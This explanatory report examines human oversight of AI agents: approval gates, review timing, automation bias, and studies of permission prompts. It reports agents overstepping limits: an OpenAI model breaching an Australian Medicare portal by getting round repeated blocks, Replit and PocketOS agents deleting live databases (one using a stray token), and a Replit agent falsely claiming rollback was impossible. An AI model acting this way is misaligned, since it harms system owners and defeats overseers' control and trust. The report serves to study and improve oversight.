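A restored agent may also repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Ordinary payment software guards against this by attaching a key to each request and ignoring a second request with the same key. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the retry may not match the original. As a precaution, the harness can base the key on the order number instead of the agent's wording, and check with the payment provider before the agent resumes.

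The reviewer should therefore find the cause before she lets the agent try again. In the headphones case, the shop might require the agent to retrieve the signature field before it can issue a refund. The clerk can then run the changed agent on past claims, some with signatures and some without, to see whether it handles both correctly. She should also search the record for earlier refunds with the same fault, since her random sample will have caught only a few.

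### What the Medicare portal breach shows about delay

In 2026, OpenAI reviewed records of its earlier training and evaluation runs and discovered that one of its models had broken into an Australian government website. It had begun the review after its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to OpenAI's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was an experimental internal one without the full safeguards of the company's public products. While researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions, it gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

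The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to compile a timeline, which supplies all but the last of these dates:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
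| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 14 September | They begin checking the flaw, with repairs also under way | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

The breach happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. That would explain why Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a figure one day higher. The announcement date comes from *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

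OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach. It had kept enough of a record to reconstruct what happened, but the review that found the breach covered what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A random sample of any practical size would almost certainly have missed one bad run among so many. Flagging suspicious runs might have worked better. Jose and Thomas report that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent and that it found a way around the blocks. If those refusals appeared in OpenAI's logs, a rule that flagged agents for persisting after a refusal could have brought the run to someone's attention in June. Australian government systems also failed to detect the breach, and Albanese said investigators would examine why.

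OpenAI took another 29 days to report the breach, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then emailed its notice to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

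The first notice was inaccurate despite a month of checking. The email of 10 September said OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the later public statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved. A provisional warning in August would have let Services Australia start working on the flaw about four weeks earlier, and OpenAI could have corrected the details afterwards.

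Repair started quickly by comparison, as security staff saw the email on a Friday afternoon and repairs were under way by Monday. But by then the flaw had been open for at least 87 days, and OpenAI said that exploiting it required no private account or password, so anyone else who discovered it could have used it too. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own repairs by adding network restrictions and monitoring. Services Australia can replace exposed credentials and delete stray files, but nobody can undo the disclosure of what the model read.

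The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The impact was minor largely because the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems that handle individual Medicare claims. The same delays after a breach of those systems could have done far more harm.

### When reviewing afterwards is enough

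After-the-fact review suits work that someone can undo, where each mistake does little harm and a reviewer looks soon enough. How soon depends on the action. Suppose customers spend a tenth of the remaining mistaken credits each day. A clerk who reviews them the next day can still cancel 90%, but after a week she can cancel only 48%. She also needs the authority to suspend the agent as soon as she finds a repeating fault.

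Anthropic found that only 0.8% of sampled agent actions appeared irreversible, so much agent work may be reversible enough to review afterwards. An organisation can also start with stricter checks and move to after-the-fact review as evidence accumulates, as in a staged release of medical AI.

At the refund shop, after-the-fact review works well for stock records, and also for small credits if the clerk reads a sample every day. Confirmation emails cannot be recalled once sent, but a mistaken one does so little harm that the shop may reasonably accept the risk. Card refunds of more than $1,000 are a poor fit, and they are rare enough for a clerk to check each one before the money leaves.

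## Where to place approval gates

Card refunds of more than $1,000 are hard to recover, so the refund shop wants a clerk to approve each one before the money leaves. An approval gate works only if the agent has no other way to pay and the clerk can see what the payment will do. Each gate also interrupts someone, so the shop has to decide where to put its gates and how many steps the agent may take between them.

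### How a gate holds an action

Suppose the agent is about to refund $1,500 to a customer's card. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool, the card and the amount. The harness intercepts the call before it reaches the payment provider and checks whether it needs a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends first applying rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sending whatever neither covers to a person. The shop might forbid changes to customers' bank details, allow corrections to stock records and send large card refunds to the clerk. When an agent writes a whole program instead of a single call, the system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans the code for sensitive tools and pauses before running it.

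The harness then saves the exact call and sends it to the clerk, who should see the saved call and not just the agent's description of it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of eight people supervising agents, in which the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the reported action and the real one. In one case the activity list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9th selected. For the refund, the clerk's screen should show the amount, the card, the carrier's record and a note that the shop can rarely get such a payment back.

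If she approves, the harness runs the saved call and gives the result to the agent, which carries on. If she lowers the amount to $1,200, the harness should check the edited call against the rules again and tell the agent about the change. Otherwise the confirmation email may still promise $1,500. If she refuses, the harness should give the agent her reason, or the agent may propose the same refund again in different words. The system in *ClawGuard* (2026) blocks and logs any call that nobody answers within a time limit, whereas at level 6 in Sheridan and Verplank's table, the computer goes ahead unless a human vetoes the action in time.

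### Changes between approval and execution

Suppose the agent proposes the refund at 10:00 and the clerk approves it at 10:20. If a colleague refunded the same order at 10:10, the customer is refunded twice and receives $3,000 in total. The approval was sound given what the clerk saw, but the facts changed before the payment. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that even a short delay can cause one when an agent works through a mouse and keyboard. For example, the page may shift so that a click meant for "Save draft" lands on "Send".

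The action itself can also change after approval. If the harness only tells the agent that the clerk approved the call, the agent may write a new one with a different amount. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) avoids this by resuming from the saved call.

*Guarded Commits* (2026) also ties the approval to the evidence the person reviewed. In the shop, an approval could record which version of the order and the refund policy the clerk saw, work only once, and expire after an hour. Just before paying, the harness would compare the order with that version and request her approval again if anything relevant had changed. A colleague could still issue a refund between the comparison and the payment. To prevent a second refund, the payment system has to check that none exists and make the payment in a single operation.

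*Agent-First Tool API* lets the agent work on other tasks while it waits for an answer. This saves time, but the agent may alter the records that a pending approval depends on, so the final comparison matters even more.

### Rules that exist only in the instructions

Writing "ask before deleting anything" in the agent's instructions is much easier than building a gate, but whether the agent stops then depends on the model following the instruction each time.

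In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that it deleted a live database anyway, with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, and announced better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent.

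A gate outside the model would have held the deletion until Lemkin answered. He might still have approved it if the request had made the live database look like a test copy. The gate also wouldn't have stopped the false statement about rollback, because that wasn't an action. Separating the databases gives stronger protection during development, because the agent can't reach the live data even if someone approves the wrong command.

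Instructions can also disappear during a long session. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called context compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested an agent that was cleaning up an inbox and had been told to get the user's approval before deleting emails. The agent never deleted emails without approval in 100 sessions before compaction, but it did so in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the rule. When the user restated the rule after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions, so restating the rule helps but doesn't replace an approval gate.

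*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separated the effect of summarising from that of losing the rules. Agents never overstepped their authority when the summary kept the authorisation and confirmation rules, but did so in 87% of cases when it left them out. The test used areas of work where such violations were already common, so 87% is not a typical rate. Approval rules also seem especially likely to get lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real user sessions and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

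Even a gate outside the model fails if the agent can find a way around it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of car rental software, with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had run into a problem with its credentials, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that it found an access token elsewhere in the system and used that. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the token was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the database. The cloud provider did not ask for confirmation.

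A gate on the agent's usual tools would not have caught a call made with a stray token. *Guarded Commits* therefore gives the credential only to the software that verifies the approval. In the refund shop, only the gate should hold a key to the payment provider.

### What Operator's confirmations can catch

Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, relies on its model to request the user's confirmation, which OpenAI trained it to do before significant actions such as placing an order or sending an email. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that, in a test of 607 tasks in 20 risky categories, the model requested confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. In the other 8%, the user would have had no chance to object at that point.

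OpenAI had first run the model without safeguards on 100 tasks resembling expected use. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: the model emailed the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and got an item wrong in a food order.

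OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. That requires users to notice nearly every mistake they are asked to approve, but people often approve harmful actions. Some mistakes are also easier to see than others. A user will probably spot the wrong recipient if the address is on the screen, but can spot the wrong reminder date only by remembering the right one. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator has selected all the emails under a label and needs the user's approval to delete them. The confirmation message doesn't show how many there are or whether the user could get them back.

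OpenAI added other safeguards for cases where confirmations work poorly. Operator declines banking transactions and asks the user to take over when a site needs a password or payment details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*. The company kept the confirmations in a later version built on its o3 model.

### Plans, actions and final results

A gate can apply to the agent's plan, to every action, to irreversible actions only, or to the finished result. With the action counts from the earlier example, the refund shop would face these choices:

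| Gate on | Decisions a day | What the clerk can stop | What gets past her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | One per plan | A misunderstood goal | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Every action | 903 | Any single action that looks wrong | Harm spread over several harmless-looking actions |
| Irreversible actions | 303, or 3 if emails are exempt | Mistakes about to become permanent | Reversible mistakes, until someone reviews them |
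| The final result | About 300, one per claim | Anything visible in the finished claim | Anything the agent has already done |

Approving a plan takes little time and can prevent a lot of wasted work, but many errors arise later. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 37 of the 95 failed runs first went wrong when the agent was scoping the task or planning, and 34 when it was carrying out a step. A plan gate could therefore have prevented at most about two in five of the failures, and probably fewer, since agents also plan during a run. In the headphones case, the plan "Refund customers whose parcels never arrived" was sensible and would have passed such a gate. The agent failed later, when it misjudged whether this parcel had arrived.

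Gates on every action are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 systems with runtime approval and found that most ask about single commands or calls. One problem is the number of prompts, and another is that each prompt shows only a small part of the work. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an agent that sends a file. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, but the file was made from raw data that the user had restricted at the start. Similarly, the refund agent could split a $1,500 refund into two $750 payments, each under the shop's limit.

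The paper's remedy is to show the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones, compared with the user's original policy. The shop could show the clerk a running total of each customer's refunds. The paper also warns that such summaries create new risks. If the total leaves out a payment, for example, the clerk may trust it without checking, so she needs a link to the underlying records.

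Gating only irreversible actions usually gives the most protection per decision, as long as the shop classifies actions by their effects. Chen and colleagues point out that a mouse click is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Irreversibility alone is too broad a test for the refund shop, because it would also gate confirmation emails. The shop should exempt those emails so that the clerk reviews only the three card refunds.

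A gate on the final result is safe if the agent has worked on a copy until then. For example, programmers often let an agent edit a separate branch of their code, so that merging it into the protected main branch is the only irreversible step. A single gate before the merge then covers both the final result and the irreversible action. But an error in the second step may go unnoticed until after the fiftieth, when the agent has to redo almost everything.

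### How often to stop in a chain of steps

Checking too often wastes the reviewer's time, and checking too rarely wastes work. A short calculation finds the best compromise.

Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the chance that a step goes wrong, *r* the cost of redoing a step, and *n* the number of steps between checks. A check every *n* steps costs *c*/*n* per step. A stretch of *n* steps contains an error about *np* of the time, if *np* is small. The error falls on average about halfway through, and every step after it builds on it, so the agent has to redo about *n*/2 steps. That costs *np* × *nr*/2 per stretch, or *npr*/2 per step. Altogether:

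> overhead per step ≈ c/n + npr/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

> best interval ≈ √(2c/(pr))

If a check takes 20 seconds, 2% of steps go wrong and redoing a step takes 60 seconds, the best interval is √33.3, or about 6 steps. The table below uses a more exact calculation, which adds up the redo cost for every place where the first error could fall:

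| Steps between checks | Checking, seconds per step | Redoing, seconds per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 21.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 22.6 | 23.0 |

For a 50-step task, checking every 6 steps adds about 6 minutes in total, compared with 18 minutes for checking every step and 19 for checking only at the end. Any interval from 4 to 9 steps adds less than 8 seconds per step, so the shop can use rough estimates of *p* and *r* and put its checks at natural breaks in the work.

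The formula assumes that checks find every error, that redone steps succeed and that someone can undo the errors. The first assumption is optimistic. If each check has an independent 50% chance of finding an existing error, the error survives one extra interval on average. The agent then redoes about 1.5*n* steps instead of 0.5*n*, and the best interval falls to about 3 steps. If the reviewer misses the error for the same reason every time, checking more often won't help, and she needs better evidence.

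Assuming that redone steps succeed makes little difference when only 2% of steps fail, but it matters more for an unreliable agent. If nobody can undo an error, the formula doesn't apply, and the check has to come before the irreversible step. With the same figures, a 20-second check that catches every error is worthwhile if the harm from a mistake is worth more than 20 ÷ 0.02 = 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) of someone's time. Most wrong payments of $1,500 would easily exceed that.

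### Testing intermediate checks with people

Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed model from observing how people handle agents' errors. A user first confirms whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, they diagnose the problem by reviewing the steps from the beginning, correct the first wrong one, and wait while the agent redoes the rest. The model gives each step its own chance of success and its own times for confirming, diagnosing and redoing. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the next checkpoint that minimises the expected time remaining from each possible starting point. Unlike the square-root formula, it accounts for the chance that redone steps fail again.

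The simple formula can include diagnosis if *r* covers the time to inspect a step as well as to redo it. One of Zhou and colleagues' simulations of image editing used 10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step, 10 to redo it and a 9% chance of error. For these values, the formula gives a check about every 4 steps, or every 12 if the chance of error is 1%. In the detailed model, one check at the end was also enough for a 16-step task with a 1% chance of error.

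The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Participants spent more time confirming overall, but each check took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

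Intermediate checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Every trial in the timing comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates used to set the schedules, about a third of such tasks would have had no error, and the extra checks would only have made those tasks slower. The average saving in ordinary use is therefore probably smaller than 13.54%.

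The participants also spent 78% of the measured time waiting while the agent worked. A clerk who can do something else meanwhile loses less time when the agent redoes steps. If each redone step takes 6 seconds of her attention instead of 60 seconds of waiting, the best interval in the earlier example rises from 6 steps to 18. The scheduling model accounts only for time, and Zhou and colleagues leave compulsory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

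### How often deployed agents stop

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems that were in use or in pilot trials. Among the 60 systems whose builders reported how many steps the agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% take at most ten and 47% take fewer than five. These figures are close to the 6 steps in the example, but the survey didn't measure the cost of checks or errors, so the match may be a coincidence.

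In interviews, builders said they deliberately limited the steps because the problems were complex, the agents planned unpredictably and answers had to be timely. Agents that serve outside customers often followed fixed sequences of actions and required approval at critical steps. Six of the 20 teams interviewed avoided many gates by giving their agents read-only access. One such agent diagnoses faults in live computer systems and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out.

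Waiting for a person was often acceptable. Fifteen of the 20 agents could work in the background, and 66% of the surveyed systems reported to have or lack a time limit allowed minutes or longer for a response. A shop that can also wait could let the clerk decide on the day's large refund requests in one batch.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. More reliable agents can reasonably run longer between checks, but the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the chance of error per step. If that chance falls to a tenth of its previous value, the interval only roughly triples.

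## Why people approve harmful actions, and what helps

Even a well-placed gate depends on the person who answers it, and people often approve actions that they should refuse.

### Automation bias, approval fatigue and rare faults

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own checking or contrary evidence. The refund clerk shows it if she notices a signature in the tracking record but approves the refund anyway because she assumes the agent had a good reason to recommend it. People also agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own, according to research on anchoring cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). An approval gate normally shows the agent's decision first.

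A clerk with approval fatigue may know that the agent makes mistakes but be too tired from earlier requests to read closely enough to find them. Automation bias can affect even the first request of the day, so a shop that only reduces fatigue may still approve bad refunds.

Careful reading is harder to sustain when faults are rare. If one request in 200 is wrong and the clerk reads 30 an hour, nearly seven hours pass on average between bad ones. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One had examined the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Checking a reliable system less often is sensible up to a point, but the clerk can't tell in advance which request will be wrong.

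These problems predate AI agents. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when she needs to step in. Security researchers later found that few people read permission screens on their phones, and that people tend to accept familiar-looking consent dialogs.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

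In August 2026 Anthropic published a controlled comparison of people and an automated check in which a model judges each command before it runs. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

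The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

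The testers would have added very little to the check. If they had reviewed only the 116 commands that the check allowed, and had decided as they did in the study, they would have stopped six, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it about 83% of the time.

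In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

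Skipping approval prompts can lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and identified user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user let actions run without approval. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action.

### How far the result applies to real work

People might not behave the same way at work, which is a bigger concern than sampling error. With a sample of this size, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way.

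The testers used an environment set up for the study, so they lost nothing if a command deleted a file. They also didn't know the code as well as its owner would, which makes it harder to tell whether a command threatens something important. Some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But people may be more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to support making the automated check the default.

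The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how well people catch harmful requests, because nobody can calculate a catch rate without knowing how many requests were harmful. If only 1% were, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests. A careless reviewer could also approve 97%, and the 3% she refuses might all be harmless. The 39% rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret, since people often reject a plan simply because they want something else. Still, such frequent rejections suggest that many users read plans closely enough to object.

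Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of work. Still, the results show that people let serious harm through on their own projects too.

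Catch rates are higher in studies where people expect trouble. Players of scalex.dev's browser game caught about two thirds of the threats. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, participants with a basic approval prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests, but half the requests they saw were unsafe. A clerk who might see one bad refund a day is in a situation more like that of Anthropic's testers. Until the shop has measured its own catch rate, it is safest to assume that the rate for routine approvals is low.

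### How programmers say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Another 31.8% said they check only which file the request names, and 25.2% only the command or title.

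Their attention depends on the request. When a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, 76.6% look more closely, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) are more willing to grant read-only access. Most would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%).

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another, asked to deliver something in three hours, would read nothing and test the result instead. Time pressure can therefore do as much damage as frequent requests, and a manager who sets tight deadlines may undo the benefit of a well-designed gate.

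Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so these percentages may not apply to programmers in general. The percentages are also self-reported, and people may overestimate how carefully they read, just as many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were confident about code with a hidden defect.

The interviews also point to a problem with software that learns from past approvals. If a programmer clicks "allow" fifty times because she is in a hurry, the software may infer that she wants such actions allowed automatically. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. They suggest letting people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still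 staying within his limits.

### How sending more requests can let more harm through

If attention runs out, every harmless request a person reads leaves less for the harmful ones. Turan simulated this with the 125 coding-agent actions from *Oversight Has a Capacity*, 83 of which counted as dangerous. An automated guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. Her reliability, meaning her chance of stopping a dangerous action, follows this rule:

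> reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never above 1 or below 0.2

By the 50th review, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops only half of the dangerous actions she sees, and from the 65th onwards she stops one in five.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard scores it too low or because the reviewer is too tired to notice it. Lowering the threshold reduces the guard's mistakes but gives the reviewer more to read. Turan tried different thresholds and found that the least harm got through well before everything went to the reviewer:

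| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that pass at the best share | Dangerous actions that pass if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions pass at the best setting and about 47 pass when the reviewer gets every request. The guard rated most of the extra requests low-risk, and reading them tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

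The result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, because if the reviewer's reliability never fell, sending everything to the reviewer would always stop the most harm. The reviewer also never recovers, although a real clerk can take a break. The percentages are higher because the list contains many hard cases.

Anthropic's figures fell from 17% to 5%, a drop of about 70%, which is roughly comparable to the 80% drop that Turan assumed. But Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the beginning. The simulation is a good reason to test whether fewer requests would help, but a shop can't use it to decide what share to send for review.

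### Asking less often

Yan (2026) tested two ways of reducing requests in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The analysis covered 113 people without professional software backgrounds, who each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task.

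One group was asked to approve every action. For the second, a model had already decided which actions could run without approval, and it sent ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or require approval first.

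| Arrangement | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model filters the requests | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person writes standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Fewer requests did not lead to better decisions. The filter removed almost half of the requests and still sent people every action that went too far, but people approved 46% of those actions. Standing rules did worse. After adjustment, the people who used them had a blocking rate about 20 percentage points lower than people who were asked to approve every action. Writing the rules also took time, so the time saved was too uncertain to count on.

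The standing rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The decisions therefore came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the excess actions they saw. For private data, "never" would have blocked every excess action without stopping anything the task needed, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Setting "never" for the few things an agent has no reason to do takes seconds and doesn't depend on anyone paying attention later.

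The experiment doesn't refute Turan's model. Even the busiest group answered only 18 requests, fewer than the 25 that Turan's reviewer handles perfectly. Participants may also have liked some of the extras, since 88% of those who approved everything let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. A programmer who faces hundreds of prompts might benefit much more from a filter, and Anthropic's early and late figures are consistent with this. But in a short session, filtering seems to save time without making people better at spotting problems.

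*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a study of computer-use agents with a similar result. The choice of oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. The shop therefore also needs to improve what the clerk sees and does once a request reaches her.

### Approving plans

One plan can replace dozens of small requests, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans more than with single commands. A plan is usually in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which she knows best, while judging a shell command may require technical knowledge she lacks.

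Developers also help write plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes "co-planning", in which a developer and an agent agree on goals and requirements before the work starts. This may mean drafting a plan together or giving the agent part of a solution. Co-planning takes time at the start, but it gives the developer a clearer idea of what to look for later.

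The evidence for plan approval is still indirect, because a rejection rate doesn't show whether people reject the harmful plans. Plan approval also tempts people to rely too much on the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The headphones refund went wrong even though the plan was sensible. The clerk can therefore approve plans to save time on reversible steps, but should still check each card refund over $1,000.

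### Showing what an action will do

A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives this as an example of a prompt that shows the command but not its effect. Reading such a prompt more carefully wouldn't help much.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested clearer displays with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. The most detailed display included the paper's remedy, a statement of the action's combined effect.

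| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

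Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Stating the effect also saved about five seconds compared with the full log. With each display, people still approved 7 of the 30 hardest cases, in which the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

The richest display took about twice as long as the short description. That is 28 minutes instead of 14 for 50 requests a day, and more than nine hours instead of four and a half for 1,000. Good displays are therefore more practical for a shop that sends fewer requests.

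If 1% of requests are harmful and the results hold outside the study, the richest display would stop about 31 more harmful requests per 10,000 than the short description. Reviewers would spend 47 more hours reading, or about an hour and a half for each additional harmful request stopped. If the small drop in safe approvals is real, they would also refuse about 19 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one they stopped. That tradeoff is poor for an $80 credit but reasonable for a $1,500 refund. The calculation is probably optimistic, because people who rarely see a harmful request may pay less attention than the volunteers did.

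More information can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's steps made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. One possible cause was that the display put green ticks beside requirements that had not been met. In the refund shop, the agent's claim that a parcel never arrived should appear next to the carrier's record, without a tick.

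### Rotation and forced delay

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, but they argue for such measures without testing them. The likely benefit depends on how well a fresh reviewer performs. In Turan's simulation, five reviewers who each took 25 of the 125 actions would stop every dangerous one. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% even early in a session, so rotating them could have raised the overall catch rate from 13.6% to about 17% at best.

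Rotating reviewers adds no reading time, but each new reviewer has to find out what the agent is doing. If that takes five minutes, four handovers add 20 minutes. Rotation makes more sense for refunds, where each case is separate, than for a long programming task that only one person understands.

A forced delay disables the "approve" button for a few seconds or until the reviewer has done something, such as opening the tracking record. Evidence for this comes mainly from older research on security warnings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which participants were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision when the interface temporarily blocked risky actions. It also notes that people get used to repeated warnings, though changing how the warnings look slows this.

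Interruption seems to help most when the reviewer can check the facts easily. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 people in which 25.0% noticed a risk when alerts interrupted their work, compared with 8.6% when they saw only a static notice. The gains were largest in tasks where checking took little effort. A button that unlocks when the clerk opens the carrier's record puts the evidence in front of her, while a blank ten-second wait might only give her time to look at her phone.

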